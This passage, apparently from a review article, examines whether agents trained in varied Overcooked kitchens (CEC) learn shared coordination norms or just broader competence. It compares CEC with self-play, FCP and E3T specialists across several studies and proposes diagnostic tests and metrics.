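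Recordings of the games show why. Self-play agents placed an ingredient on the middle counter as a private signal for the recipe. The conventions clashed in this case because a new partner did not know the signal, and the pair then stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Other-play shuffled only the recipe ingredients, so it could have left codes based on movements or counter positions intact. State augmentation may also have been an imperfect control for coverage, because these agents had memory and a saved position doesn't include the events that led up to it.

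Better language models were enough to handle these layouts, which Gessler and colleagues had thought would require fundamentally new methods. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to write programs that play the game. The models were told that their programs would have to work with independently written partners, but they could test each program only with copies of itself. Programs from six separate sessions with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged between 130 and 218 in cross-play across the six layouts, including 172 and 218 in the test-time pair. Some of the programs formed conventions during play, so adaptation to the partner could explain high scores in this game.

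### The consequence for varied training

Varying the kitchen also widens state coverage. Jha and colleagues' generator keeps the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places pots, onions, plates and serving points at random, and varies where the cooks start. An agent trained in millions of these kitchens has dealt with objects and cooks in many unusual positions, much as a state-augmented agent has.

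Better cross-play in Overcooked after this training therefore isn't enough to show that the agents learned a shared norm. Success in two of the five standard layouts, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, is especially weak evidence because ordinary self-play agents in Gessler and colleagues' experiment already cooperated almost perfectly there with partners they hadn't trained with.

Whether a kitchen robot's success comes from norms or coverage matters in practice because the two explanations make different predictions about new tasks. Broad competence should be enough when a partner's actions can be taken at face value. But when several codes are equally good, as in the test-time layouts, competent strangers still need a shared code or a way to learn one.

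### A battery of tests

No single score can separate all the explanations, but a set of tests could. Each one counts mainly against one rival:

| Test | Rival it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Held-out scenarios | A routine that works only in the training kitchens |
| Independent runs | Habits that suit only the agent's own copy |
| Partners from other methods | A trick peculiar to one method |
| A control matched for state coverage | Competence in more situations |
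| Identical states shown to many agents | High scores without similar choices |
| A partner with the opposite convention | Adaptation to whatever the partner does |
| Tasks that need both players | One agent doing the work alone |

Held-out scenarios show whether a skill is general if they differ from the training scenarios in ways that matter. Jha and colleagues kept the five standard layouts out of training, but their generator reused the walls of those layouts and rejected a kitchen only if its equipment was in the same positions as in a held-out one. The test kitchens therefore had familiar walls but a new arrangement of equipment. An agent could not succeed in them by repeating a memorised route, but the test is weaker evidence of how it would perform in kitchens of a new shape. The partner also has to be new, because a copy of the agent would follow the same private rules.

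Agents from independent training runs can be paired as new partners, but a few runs can settle on the same convention by chance. If two conventions are equally likely, three runs will all end up with the same one a quarter of the time, while six runs, the number Jha and colleagues used, will do so one time in 32. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to form separate clusters, which may not show up in a small number of runs. They also warn against treating each pairing as an independent observation. Eight runs make 28 pairs, but each run appears in seven of them, so one bad run affects a quarter of the pairs.

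Averages can hide these clusters. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measure two agents' compatibility by adding their two cross-play scores, one for each seating, and dividing by the sum of their self-play scores. In the invented example from earlier, where A, B and C averaged 80 in cross-play, A and C score (160 + 180)/(200 + 180) = 0.89, but A and B score (40 + 60)/(200 + 220) = 0.24. A and C may share a convention that B lacks, although, as in the Button Game, B may just be facing unfamiliar situations.

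Agreement among many runs could still come from a quirk of the method, and adding runs won't reveal it. Jha and colleagues recognised that all their agents might happen to "always rotate clockwise", so they also paired them with agents from other algorithms. For methods 𝒜 and ℬ, the relevant score is the average of

½[S(a, b, m) + S(b, a, m)]

over agents a from 𝒜 and b from ℬ. A high score counts strongly against a trick known only to one method. A low score is harder to read, because the partner may be incompetent, so b's score with its own copy should be reported too. Chirra and colleagues add that a varied collection of test partners is not necessarily representative of the partners an agent will meet in the real world. Their own programs remained compatible when different families of language model had written them, which makes a quirk of one model an unlikely explanation.

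The control for state coverage should train in one kitchen for as long as the agents with varied training, but start from a wide range of positions. When paired with a copy of itself, it would need to recover from unusual positions about as well as those agents do. If it also matched them with new partners, state coverage would be enough to explain their performance. If the agents with varied training still did better, the case for a shared convention would be stronger. Neither Jha and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included such a control among their baselines.

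Another check needs no extra training. When two agents get stuck, researchers can save the position and let each agent continue from it with a copy of itself. If neither agent recovers, the position was probably too unfamiliar. If both recover with their copies but not with each other, their habits are more likely to be incompatible.

### Partners who do the opposite

Pairing an agent with a partner who uses the opposite convention can show whether the agent has learned a fixed convention or adapts to its partner. Ni and colleagues describe a signalling game that shows the difference. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. Bob sees the action and guesses the number, gaining 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong. He can also pass and score 0. Bob then learns the number. Each Alice has her own code, such as action A for 1 and action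 B for 2.

Suppose the numbers are random and Alice always uses a different action for each number. The expected totals for four kinds of Bob are:

| Bob's approach | Alice uses Bob's code | Alice's code never matches Bob's |
|---|---|---|
| Always trusts his own code | 16 | −16 |
| Always passes | 0 | 0 |
| Assumes nothing and learns the code | about 13 | about 13 |
| Trusts his own code until it fails, then learns | 16 | about 12 |

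The Bob who assumes nothing passes the first time he sees each of three actions, and works out the fourth by elimination. He would do just as well with any code, so his high score with a stranger is not evidence of a shared convention. The Bob in the last row has a convention and can also adapt. The only sign of his convention is the drop from 16 to 12, all of which comes early in the game. Researchers should therefore look at scores over the course of an episode as well as the total.

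An agent trained with many partners doesn't necessarily learn to adapt to each one. Ni and colleagues trained one agent, Bob, with pools of different partners, called Alices. As the pools grew, Bob had more trouble adapting, and it settled into a fixed way of playing that was a compromise across all the Alices.

In a mirror-symmetric kitchen, the mirror-image policy φπ makes a good opposite partner because it is as skilled as π but goes round the other way. If S(π, φπ, m) is far below S(π, π, m) throughout, the cook probably depends on a fixed direction. An early drop followed by recovery suggests adaptation, and no drop suggests that direction never mattered much. The reflected partner may also create unfamiliar positions, so this test works best alongside the check in which each agent continues with its own copy.

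### Tasks that need two

Jha and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score well by working effectively but independently. One way to detect this is to pair the agent with an idle partner that stays out of the way. If the agent scores 160 with the idle partner and 180 with an active one, cooperation accounts for at most a small part of the result.

An even better test uses a task that can't succeed if one partner is idle, such as Forced Coordination or Zhang and colleagues' foraging game. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses Forced Coordination, Asymmetric Advantages, and a layout called Pipeline, on the grounds that high scores in them require collaboration. Asymmetric Advantages is a weaker choice because a cook can make soup alone, though more slowly.

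A task can require two players without requiring a convention. In Forced Coordination, for example, state augmentation nearly eliminated the gap. The most informative tasks require both players and offer several equally good ways to work together.

### Comparing choices in the same state

Researchers can test whether agents would make the same choice by putting many of them in the same state and comparing their actions. Scores don't show this, because they measure only whether two agents succeed together.

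McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced a measure called expected action variation. They collect states from simulated games, sample each agent's actions repeatedly in every state, and record how often it chooses each one. For agents i and j in state s, the difference is

½ Σₐ |πᵢ(a | s) − πⱼ(a | s)|,

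where πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that agent i chooses action a. Expected action variation is the average of this over all the states and pairs of agents. It runs from 0, when the agents' probabilities are identical, to 1, when no two agents ever choose the same action. (McKee and colleagues' pseudocode omits the ½, without which the maximum would be 2.) In their Overcooked experiments, the measure averaged 0.15 for two agents that had trained together and 0.54 for groups of eight.

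Zhang and colleagues use Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. For N agents in state s it is

H(π̄) − (1/N) Σⱼ H(πⱼ),

where π̄ is the average of the agents' probabilities and H(p) = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a). The divergence is high when each agent is predictable but the group as a whole is not. Zhang and colleagues replay recorded games to eight agents and average the result over states. They also report the smallest divergence between any two agents, because a varied group can still contain near-duplicates.

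For a small example, take two agents and two states. In one state, the cook is in the corner of a ring-shaped kitchen and can go clockwise or anticlockwise. In the other, the cook is holding an onion in front of a pot that needs one:

| State | Agent A | Agent B | Action variation | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | clockwise 0.8, anticlockwise 0.2 | clockwise 0.2, anticlockwise 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.28 bits |
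| Pot | adds onion 1.0 | adds onion 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.30 | 0.14 bits |

In the corner, the action variation is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. The two agents' probabilities average 0.5 for each direction, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Each agent's own distribution has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the divergence is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

The averages are half as large as the corner values because the agents agree about the pot. Most states in a real game are more like the pot, so the average could be low even if the agents disagree completely in the few states where a convention matters. It therefore helps to examine those states separately, as Zhang and colleagues did.

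A low value in the corner doesn't guarantee a convention either. McKee and colleagues describe their measure as the chance that two randomly chosen agents act differently in the same state. That description is exact if each agent always makes the same choice there, but not if agents choose at random. Agents A and B above would differ 68% of the time, not the 60% that the measure gives. Two agents that each toss a fair coin would score 0 on both measures but still go in opposite directions half the time.

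High values can also mislead. McKee and colleagues point out that different actions sometimes have the same outcome, as when two routes to the pot are equally long. And if a state comes from another agent's games, disagreement may only mean that some agents have never been in that state and are acting erratically. A fairer comparison would use states that every agent can handle when paired with a copy of itself, and in which choosing differently from the partner loses points.

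## Simulation experiments that vary the scenario and keep one partner

*InfiniteKitchen*, a 2024 workshop paper by Jha, Jaques and Kleiman-Weiner, reported that self-play in varied kitchens consistently improved play with new partners. It credited "maximally general norms", but only in combination with suitable biases built into the agent's network. Graph neural networks, which treat a scene as a set of linked objects, did best. A larger study of cross-environment cooperation (CEC) followed in 2025 and made the claim about norms without that condition. It tested CEC first on a small grid and then in Overcooked.

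### The Dual Destination game

Two agents start on opposite sides of an open five-by-five grid with two green squares, and each agent is equally far from both squares. At every step, an agent can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is. The agents lose 1 point at every step but gain 3 when they are on different green squares, for a net gain of 2.

Jha and colleagues trained ordinary self-play agents and fictitious co-play (FCP) agents only on this fixed layout. They trained CEC agents on a new arrangement of starting places and green squares in every episode, but never on the fixed one. CEC took no more computing than ordinary self-play, and both used IPPO (independent proximal policy optimisation), a learning algorithm in which each agent learns from its own experience and treats the other as part of the environment.

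An agent that always responded perfectly to its partner's plan would lose a point on each of the first three steps and gain 2 on each of the other 97. Its total of 191, divided by the maximum of 200 for 100 steps, gives a normalised score of 0.955. With new partners, CEC agents averaged 0.931 (standard error 0.013) on the fixed layout and 0.966 on 100 new layouts, where the green squares were presumably often closer. Self-play agents did badly with new partners even on the layout they trained on. FCP agents did better there but failed when the squares moved.

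Because the fixed layout is a tie, some pairs of CEC agents should clash at first, but a rough calculation suggests that they may have corrected their clashes. A step towards the wrong square delays the reward by two steps, and each step of delay lowers the score by 3 points. If half the pairs set off for the same square, the average would be 0.940 if one agent turned back after one step and 0.925 if it turned back after two. The reported score lies between these two values.

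Agents that shared a tie-breaking habit but wasted a step or two would score about the same as agents that gave way to a partner already heading for one square. The two cases could be told apart only by a record of the agents' first moves. The difference matters because giving way doesn't require any prior agreement about who goes where.

### Restricted views and extra goals

In one variation, agents could see only the three-by-three block of squares around them. CEC agents scored 0.74 with new partners, compared with 0.61 for FCP and 0.03 for ordinary self-play. The FCP figure is presumably for the layout it had trained on, since FCP failed on other layouts in the original game. If CEC agents rely on watching their partners, a restricted view should lower their score, because they would notice a clash later. But the restricted view also made them search for the green squares, so the drop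 from 0.931 is only weak evidence that they rely on watching.

Another variation added two pink squares. The agents now scored by standing on different green squares or on different pink ones, so the fixed layout had four equally good solutions. Jha and colleagues wanted to know whether self-play or a population of partners would be enough once the task itself offered more variety. Neither was, but CEC also did far worse than before:

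| Training method | Fixed layout | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| CEC | 0.404 | 0.446 |
| FCP | 0.251 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary self-play | 0.083 | 0.004 |

The low score on the fixed layout is expected, since varied training cannot break a four-way tie. The 0.446 on new layouts is more damaging because, when squares are placed randomly, one colour usually requires less walking, and agents that had all learned to take the quickest option would nearly always agree.

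Perhaps the agents hadn't mastered the harder game, in which case they would also score badly with their own copies. Or the agents in each run may have learned to favour one colour. Walking two extra steps to reach it loses only 6 points out of a possible 200, so "always go to green" does almost as well in self-play as the more sensible rule, and it may be easier to learn. If agents favoured green in half the runs and pink in the other half, they would fail with about half their new partners and score close to what was observed. In that case, the penalty for walking was too small to lead agents in separate runs to the same rule. Jha and colleagues conclude only that the effect of task complexity needs more work.

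### How the generator builds a kitchen

For Overcooked, a program builds each training kitchen as follows:

1. Choose one of the five standard layouts at random and remove everything except the walls and floor.
2. Place a plate pile, an onion pile, a pot and a serving point on walls that a cook can reach.
3. Add a second one of each on walls that are still free.
4. Place the two cooks on the floor at random. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where a barrier divides the kitchen, put one cook on each side.
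5. Half the time, rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees.
6. Fill in the surroundings with walls to make a nine-by-nine grid.
7. If the equipment is in the same positions as in a held-out kitchen, start again.

Steps 2 and 4 make every kitchen solvable. Without them, the generator would sometimes put the only pot where no cook could reach it, and the agents would learn nothing from that episode. The generator runs fast enough for an agent to train at 10 million steps a minute on one graphics processor, so the full 3 billion training steps take about five hours. Episodes last a few hundred steps, so an agent trains in around ten million of the 1.16 × 10^17 possible kitchens.

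But a solvable kitchen doesn't necessarily need two cooks. Three of the five floor plans have no barrier, so either cook can reach everything. Even in kitchens based on Forced Coordination, the random placement often removes the need to cooperate. If each object were equally likely to land on either side of the barrier, one of the cooks would have a complete set of equipment in about 57% of these kitchens, and objects on the shared counter would raise that figure. CEC agents therefore spend most of their training in kitchens where each could make soup alone, so they mainly practice staying out of each other's way and get less practice handing things over.

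### The specialists

Jha and colleagues compared CEC with three kinds of specialist, each trained in a single standard kitchen: ordinary self-play agents, FCP agents and agents trained by a method called E3T. They trained six agents of each kind per kitchen, for 3 billion steps each, and tested the specialists in the same kitchen they had trained in. A CEC agent trained for about 600 million steps in kitchens with the same walls as the test kitchen, but never in the test kitchen.

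E3T stands for Efficient End-to-End Training. Yan, Guo and colleagues, in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, proposed it in 2023 as a cheaper alternative to training a whole population of partners. The agent's partner is a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random:

π_p = ε π_r + (1 − ε) π_e.

Here π_e is the agent's own policy, π_r chooses each of the six possible actions with equal probability, and ε is the share of noise. With ε = 0.5, a partner takes the action its policy favours 58% of the time, because one in six random actions also matches it. The partner completes five planned actions in a row only about 7% of the time, so a private routine that depends on exact timing rarely works.

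E3T also trains the agent to predict its partner's next action from the previous five states and the partner's actions in them. The agent uses this prediction when choosing its own action. The copy playing the partner gets a random prediction instead, which makes it behave a little like a person who ignores the AI.

E3T averaged 114.1 points across the five standard kitchens when paired with models that imitate human players, compared with 89.7 for the best population method and 65.8 for self-play. Training took 1.9 hours per agent, against 17.9 for that population method. Forecasting alone improved on self-play in every kitchen when the partners were agents from other methods. Noise alone helped in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where an agent can score no points unless its partner does its share of the work. Yan and colleagues therefore set ε to 0 in that kitchen and 0.5 in the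 others for their main comparison.

Training with noise also helped outside Overcooked. In a football game with three attackers, self-play teams scored in 79% of attempts with their training partners but only 7% with players from other training runs. Adding noise raised the scoring rate with players from other runs to 49% and left the rate with training partners almost unchanged.

E3T is the closest thing in Jha and colleagues' study to a control for state coverage, because its half-random partner puts the agent in positions that self-play would avoid. It is only a rough control, since it widens coverage within a single kitchen. Jha and colleagues also seem to have used noise of about 0.5 in every kitchen, including Forced Coordination, which may have made E3T look worse than it should.

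### Cross-play in the standard kitchens

Across the five standard kitchens, CEC agents averaged 130.51 points with partners from other CEC runs, or about six and a half soups a game. None of the specialists had a cross-play average that high, even though they had trained in those kitchens. Either CEC or a version with extra training in the test kitchen had the highest average in four of the five. CEC's lead over E3T is less certain than its other leads, because the significance tests Jha and colleagues report for these kitchens compare the version with extra training to FCP and self-play.

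The agents were still getting better at working with new partners when training stopped. They improved fastest in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and more slowly in Counter Circuit, where cooks can pass onions across the middle counter at many points and walk round it in either direction. Agents trained on varied scenarios may have trouble choosing between many equally good plans, which could explain the slower progress, but Counter Circuit may also be harder for other reasons.

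Whether 130 points is impressive depends partly on how strong the specialists were. Gessler and colleagues attribute most failures with new partners in Overcooked to poor state coverage, so specialists that had practised from a wider range of positions might have scored higher. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether CEC would have beaten a well-designed specialist.

### A hundred new kitchens

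Jha and colleagues then used their generator to make 100 kitchens that none of the agents had seen. FCP and E3T agents scored zero in every one, while CEC agents still delivered soup. Two CEC agents from separate runs can therefore work together in a kitchen that is new to both.

However, the zero scores are weak evidence about cooperation, because an agent that cannot find the pot will score zero with any partner, including a copy of itself. The specialists could not cook in new kitchens, so the comparison cannot show whether they would have been worse partners than CEC agents if they had known how to cook there.

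The test also favoured CEC, because the new kitchens came from the same generator as its training kitchens. In a revised version of *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) argue that testing on the standard kitchens has a similar problem, because CEC trains on variations of them and so in effect assumes access to the test distribution. Their benchmark generates the walls as well as the equipment, without using the test kitchens as templates. They tried several methods that adjust the training kitchens as the agent learns, and only one combination of method and network generalised even partially.

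Jha and colleagues object that this benchmark includes kitchens in which nobody could make soup, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues indeed do not check whether kitchens are solvable. The two studies differ in at least two important ways, so CEC's better results could come from solvable kitchens, familiar walls or both. A generator that produced new walls and guaranteed solvable kitchens would help to separate these explanations.

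### Extra practice in one kitchen

The specialists had practised in the test kitchens and the CEC agents had not, so Jha and colleagues also fine-tuned CEC agents there. They made five copies of a trained agent and gave each another 100 million steps of self-play in one of the standard kitchens, with smaller adjustments at each update. This added about 3% to the length of training.

Fine-tuned agents had the best cross-play average of any method in the standard kitchens. In the 100 new kitchens, their average fell to 41.73 points, well below the original CEC agents' average, so fine-tuning had reduced their ability to handle unfamiliar kitchens.

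The gain with new partners is surprising, because self-play in one kitchen is exactly what makes ordinary agents incompatible. One explanation is that varied training had already given separate runs similar habits, which the extra practice made faster. Another is that the agents remained competent in so many positions that small differences in habit did little harm. Continuing the fine-tuning for much longer would be informative: if cross-play scores eventually fell while self-play scores kept rising, the agents would be drifting into private conventions despite their varied start. (All this assumes that the test partners descended from separate CEC runs. Fine-tuned copies of the same agent would share habits from the beginning.)

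### Partners trained by other methods

Jha and colleagues paired agents from all five methods (self-play, FCP, E3T, CEC and fine-tuned CEC) with one another to check that the CEC agents had not all learned the same arbitrary habit, and recorded the average score for each combination. In the standard kitchens, CEC agents worked with agents from other methods about as well as the population-trained agents did.

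Jha and colleagues also looked at individual agents in Counter Circuit. One self-play agent had learned to go clockwise, with the cook at the top doing more of the work. Another had learned to go anticlockwise, with the cook at the bottom doing more. These two struggled to play together, but a CEC agent could work with both. Maps of where the agents walked showed that the self-play agents followed a fixed route and visited at most one pot. The CEC agent covered the kitchen more evenly and spent most time near useful objects, including both pots and both onion piles. They infer that the CEC agent better understood the separate jobs involved in making soup, but concede that covering the kitchen evenly doesn't by itself prove adaptability, since an agent that moved at random would do the same.

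This is good evidence that the agents do not follow a fixed direction of travel, although it comes from only a few agents in one kitchen. It also fits the idea that CEC agents succeed because they are competent in many positions.

Jha and colleagues went on to analyse the table of scores as a game in its own right. Their approach follows Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, who describe how to simplify a complicated game by treating whole strategies as single moves. Here each "move" is a training method, and the payoff is the average score when agents from two methods play together. The replicator equation describes how the mix of methods would change if successful ones spread through a population:

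ẋᵢ = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx].

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using method i, ẋᵢ is the rate at which that share changes, and A is the table of scores. (Ax)ᵢ is method i's average score against the current population, and xᵀAx is the average score across the population. A method therefore spreads when it scores above average. In both the standard and the generated kitchens, the population moved towards CEC or fine-tuned CEC. Jha and colleagues interpret this as evidence that CEC agents "generalize robustly across different algorithms".

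That conclusion doesn't follow, because a method can also spread by doing well with its own kind. Suppose two methods have these invented scores:

| | Partner from A | Partner from B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from A | 120 | 40 |
| Agent from B | 40 | 60 |

In a population split evenly between agents from methods A and B, agents from A average 80 points and agents from B average 50, so A spreads. A takes over whenever it starts with more than 20% of the population. However, agents from B score lower with agents from A than with each other. The analysis cannot rule out that every run of method A learns the same arbitrary habit, one that agents from B don't use, because such a habit could produce the same table.

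In the generated kitchens the result was close to inevitable, because FCP and E3T agents scored zero there even with partners from their own method. On their project page, Jha and colleagues go further and call CEC a "dominant strategy", which in game theory would mean that it is the best choice whatever method the partner comes from. Movement towards CEC doesn't establish this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the finding that CEC was only about level with population-trained agents when the partners came from other methods.

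Tuyls and colleagues prove a guarantee about sampling error. If every score in the table is within 5 points of its true value, then at an equilibrium of the estimated game, no player could gain more than 10 points in the true game by switching methods. But the guarantee covers only the methods in the table, so a stronger method outside it could still displace CEC.

The scores for mixed pairs are better evidence than the population analysis because they directly measure how well CEC agents work with partners trained with other methods.

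### Adding a noisy partner

Jha and colleagues combined varied scenarios with varied partners by training E3T agents in generated kitchens, with partners that acted at random half the time. In the standard kitchens, these agents averaged 28.21 points in cross-play, compared with 130.51 for CEC alone. In the 100 new kitchens, they scored 58.13, higher than the fine-tuned agents' 41.73.

They think random partners and constantly changing kitchens together made the feedback too noisy, so the agents would have needed larger networks and more training. The learning curves partly support this, since the combined method was earning about half as much reward as CEC after the same amount of training. Yan and colleagues' results suggest an additional cause, because they found that noise did harm in Forced Coordination, the floor plan used in a fifth of the training kitchens.

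The failure is weak evidence about partner diversity in general, because a half-random cook makes mistakes but doesn't follow a different convention. It may stray from a clockwise routine, but it never deliberately goes anticlockwise. Zhang and colleagues later combined the two kinds of variety successfully with a pool of separately trained partners and 3 billion training steps per agent. More training for each agent was therefore not the only way to make the combination work.

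### Which tests for a norm CEC passed

On the project page, Jha and colleagues give role allocation and collision avoidance as examples of the general norms that CEC agents learn. Their simulations bear on this claim as follows:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Held-out scenarios | Passed for new arrangements of equipment, but not tried with new walls |
| Independent runs | Passed in the original Dual Destination game and in Overcooked; much weaker with extra goals |
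| Partners from other methods | About level with population-trained agents in the standard kitchens |
| A control matched for state coverage | None; E3T comes closest |
| Identical states shown to many agents | None |
| A partner with the opposite convention | One CEC agent worked with both a clockwise and an anticlockwise agent |
| Tasks that need both players | Passed in the original Dual Destination game; Forced Coordination was one of the five standard kitchens |

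CEC agents clearly have a general skill that helps them with at least some new partners, but the case for calling it a norm is weaker. The simulations between agents don't measure how the agents allocate roles, and the collision counts come from games with people. The simulations also don't show that separately trained agents make the same choice when several choices are equally good. The agent that could work with cooks going in either direction was probably a good partner because it had no strong preference about direction, rather than because it followed a convention.

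## Later simulations: where agreement between training runs breaks down

Jha and colleagues tested CEC in kitchens from their own generator, against specialists they had trained themselves. Other groups have since changed the kitchen walls, trained stronger specialists and tried games with more room for conflicting conventions. In these tests, CEC looks more like a way to produce capable agents than agents that agree with each other. An earlier study found that the benefits of variety depend heavily on the game.

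### Four games and up to 10,000 levels

In 2022, McKee and colleagues trained self-play agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated levels and tested them on 100 levels kept out of training. They used four games:

- Overcooked, with two cooks who share every reward
- Traffic Navigation, in which eight players cross a grid, gaining 1 point for each goal they reach and losing 1 for each collision
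- HarvestPatch, in which six players gather apples for themselves
- Capture the Flag, with two players on each team

In all four games, the gap between scores on training levels and scores on new levels shrank as the number of training levels grew, and it was close to zero at about 1,000. Even going from 1 level to 10 helped a lot. But in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, agents did best on their training levels after practising on an intermediate number, and slightly worse after 10,000.

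McKee and colleagues' Overcooked result bears on the dispute about kitchen generators. Their generator varied the kitchen's size, counter positions and equipment, and kept only kitchens where each cook could make and deliver soup alone. Agents can therefore learn to handle new walls if the training kitchens are solvable and training is long enough (3 billion steps per agent in this case). But no kitchen required two cooks, because each cook could reach everything.

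McKee and colleagues also mixed agents that had trained on different numbers of levels. In new kitchens, scores rose with the number of levels either cook had trained on. In Traffic Navigation, the closest of the four games to two cooks passing in a corridor, players did better on new levels if they or the rest of the group had trained on more levels. On the level that everyone had practised, the number of training levels made no difference. The study doesn't report SP-XP gaps, so we can't tell whether variety brought the conventions of separate runs closer together, and better navigation alone could explain the scores.

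The strangest result came from HarvestPatch, where the highest-scoring agents had trained on a single level and were playing with five others that had trained on 10,000. The lowest-scoring agents had trained on 10,000 levels and were playing with a group trained on only one. This happened on both familiar and new levels.

The rules of the game may explain this. Apples grow in patches, and a harvested apple has a 2.5% chance of growing back at each step if at least three others remain in its patch. If only one remains, the chance falls to 0.1%, so the average wait rises from 40 steps to 1,000, the length of an episode. An empty patch never recovers. The group does best if everyone leaves some apples, but any one player gains immediately by taking them. Judging from the scores, agents with wide experience probably learned some restraint, and a greedy newcomer could eat what they left. Players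 can also use a beam to remove each other from the game for 50 steps, and differences in how they used it could have contributed.

If the inference is right, varied training produced a cooperative habit that carried over to new levels and made the agents easy to exploit. In Overcooked, both partners lose points when they are mismatched, but in a social dilemma one can benefit from the mismatch. To last among strangers, a habit of restraint would then need to be combined with something else, such as a willingness to stop cooperating with players who don't cooperate.

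Partner diversity had mixed effects too. McKee and colleagues trained groups of up to eight agents (16 in Capture the Flag) on one level. Larger groups behaved more diversely in every game, but scores improved only in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, and most of the gain came from adding a second agent. In HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation, agents trained only with copies of themselves did just as well.

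### New walls and unfamiliar partners

The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, a benchmark by Ruhdorfer and colleagues, tests generalisation to new kitchens and new partners together. Agents train in generated kitchens with one to 15 walls and one or two of each piece of equipment. They then play in the five standard kitchens with copies of themselves, with agents from other runs, and with two pools of 24 specialists. Each pool includes beginners, intermediate players and experts.

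Ruhdorfer and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the training kitchens. One generated them at random, another replayed those that seemed most useful for learning, and a third made small edits to earlier kitchens. The fourth, PAIRED, trained a separate network to design kitchens in which one student agent does much better than another, which favours kitchens that are hard but possible.

None of the four came close to success. With their own copies in the standard kitchens, the PAIRED agents averaged 13 points and the others less than 5, compared with 217 for agents that had trained in those kitchens. Scores with the pool of FCP specialists show how little the PAIRED agents contributed:

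| Kitchen | Random actions | PAIRED agent | Agent trained in the test kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 66 | 72 | 121 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 7 | 46 | 126 |
| Coordination Ring | 20 | 24 | 60 |
| Forced Coordination | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Counter Circuit | 9 | 12 | 23 |

The specialist earned most of the 72 points in Cramped Room, since it averaged 66 there with a partner that acted at random, while two copies of the PAIRED agent averaged only 9. The PAIRED agent clearly helped in only one kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages. But we can learn little about whether varied training produces shared conventions from agents that can barely make soup with copies of themselves.

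Jha and colleagues' objection that the benchmark includes impossible kitchens has some merit. Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that about a quarter of the randomly generated training kitchens were unsolvable, and many others required long, inefficient walks. These layouts are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the agents still practiced for roughly 300 million steps in solvable kitchens. However, they trained for only 400 million steps in total, compared with 3 billion for CEC and for McKee and colleagues' Overcooked agents.

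Later methods did better by choosing partners as well as kitchens. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) used 6,000 small kitchens and a path-finding program to check that the cooks could reach the equipment. The agent trained with frozen earlier versions of itself, and training favoured combinations of partner and kitchen in which the pair scored poorly. In cross-play in five new kitchens, it beat agents from three other training methods, including one that used random kitchens. You, Ha and colleagues ran only three seeds and acknowledge that an agent's past selves are not a very diverse set of partners. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes a method that creates partners during training and selects those from which the agent has most to learn. When kitchens were selected in a similar way,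 the method outperformed those it was compared with on Ruhdorfer and colleagues' benchmark.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained CEC agents and tested them in 32 kitchens made by mirroring, rotating and squeezing simple floor plans. The agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup every 43 games. PAIRED agents averaged 19.9 there, and agents trained in random kitchens averaged 13.1. Ruhdorfer and colleagues conclude that CEC agents learn brittle strategies tied to the five original floor plans. They call this analysis preliminary and give few details of the retraining, so a technical mismatch could partly explain the low score. Still, it is the most direct test so far of whether CEC agents' skills extend to new floor plans.

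### A rerun against stronger specialists

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, retrained CEC with its official code and compared it with several specialists, using ten seeds for each method. Each cell below gives the average score with an agent's own copy, followed by the average in cross-play:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | FCP | CEC | State blocking |
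|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 82 / 52 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 203 / 175 | 333 / 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 221 / 219 | 257 / 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 112 / 81 | 193 / 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 / 499 | 498 / 479 | 283 / 251 | 500 / 493 |

In cross-play, FCP beat CEC in three of the first four kitchens, narrowly in Cramped Room and widely in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. FCP also won easily in Asymmetric Advantages, which Kang and colleagues left out of their main comparison because most methods do well there. Jha and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that no specialist matched CEC's cross-play average.

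The specialists were much better this time, and a faulty rerun probably doesn't explain the reversal. CEC averaged about 156 in cross-play over the five kitchens, compared with 130.51 in the original study, so it did at least as well as before if the games were of similar length.

Each side had an advantage in this comparison. Each specialist trained in the kitchen where it would later play, whereas CEC practised on generated variations of all five. But a CEC agent trained for 3 billion steps, and most specialists for 30 million. The gap between CEC and FCP was smaller than 100 to 1, because FCP also required training a pool of ten self-play agents in each kitchen. Counting the pool, FCP used about 330 million steps per kitchen, or 1.65 billion for all five.

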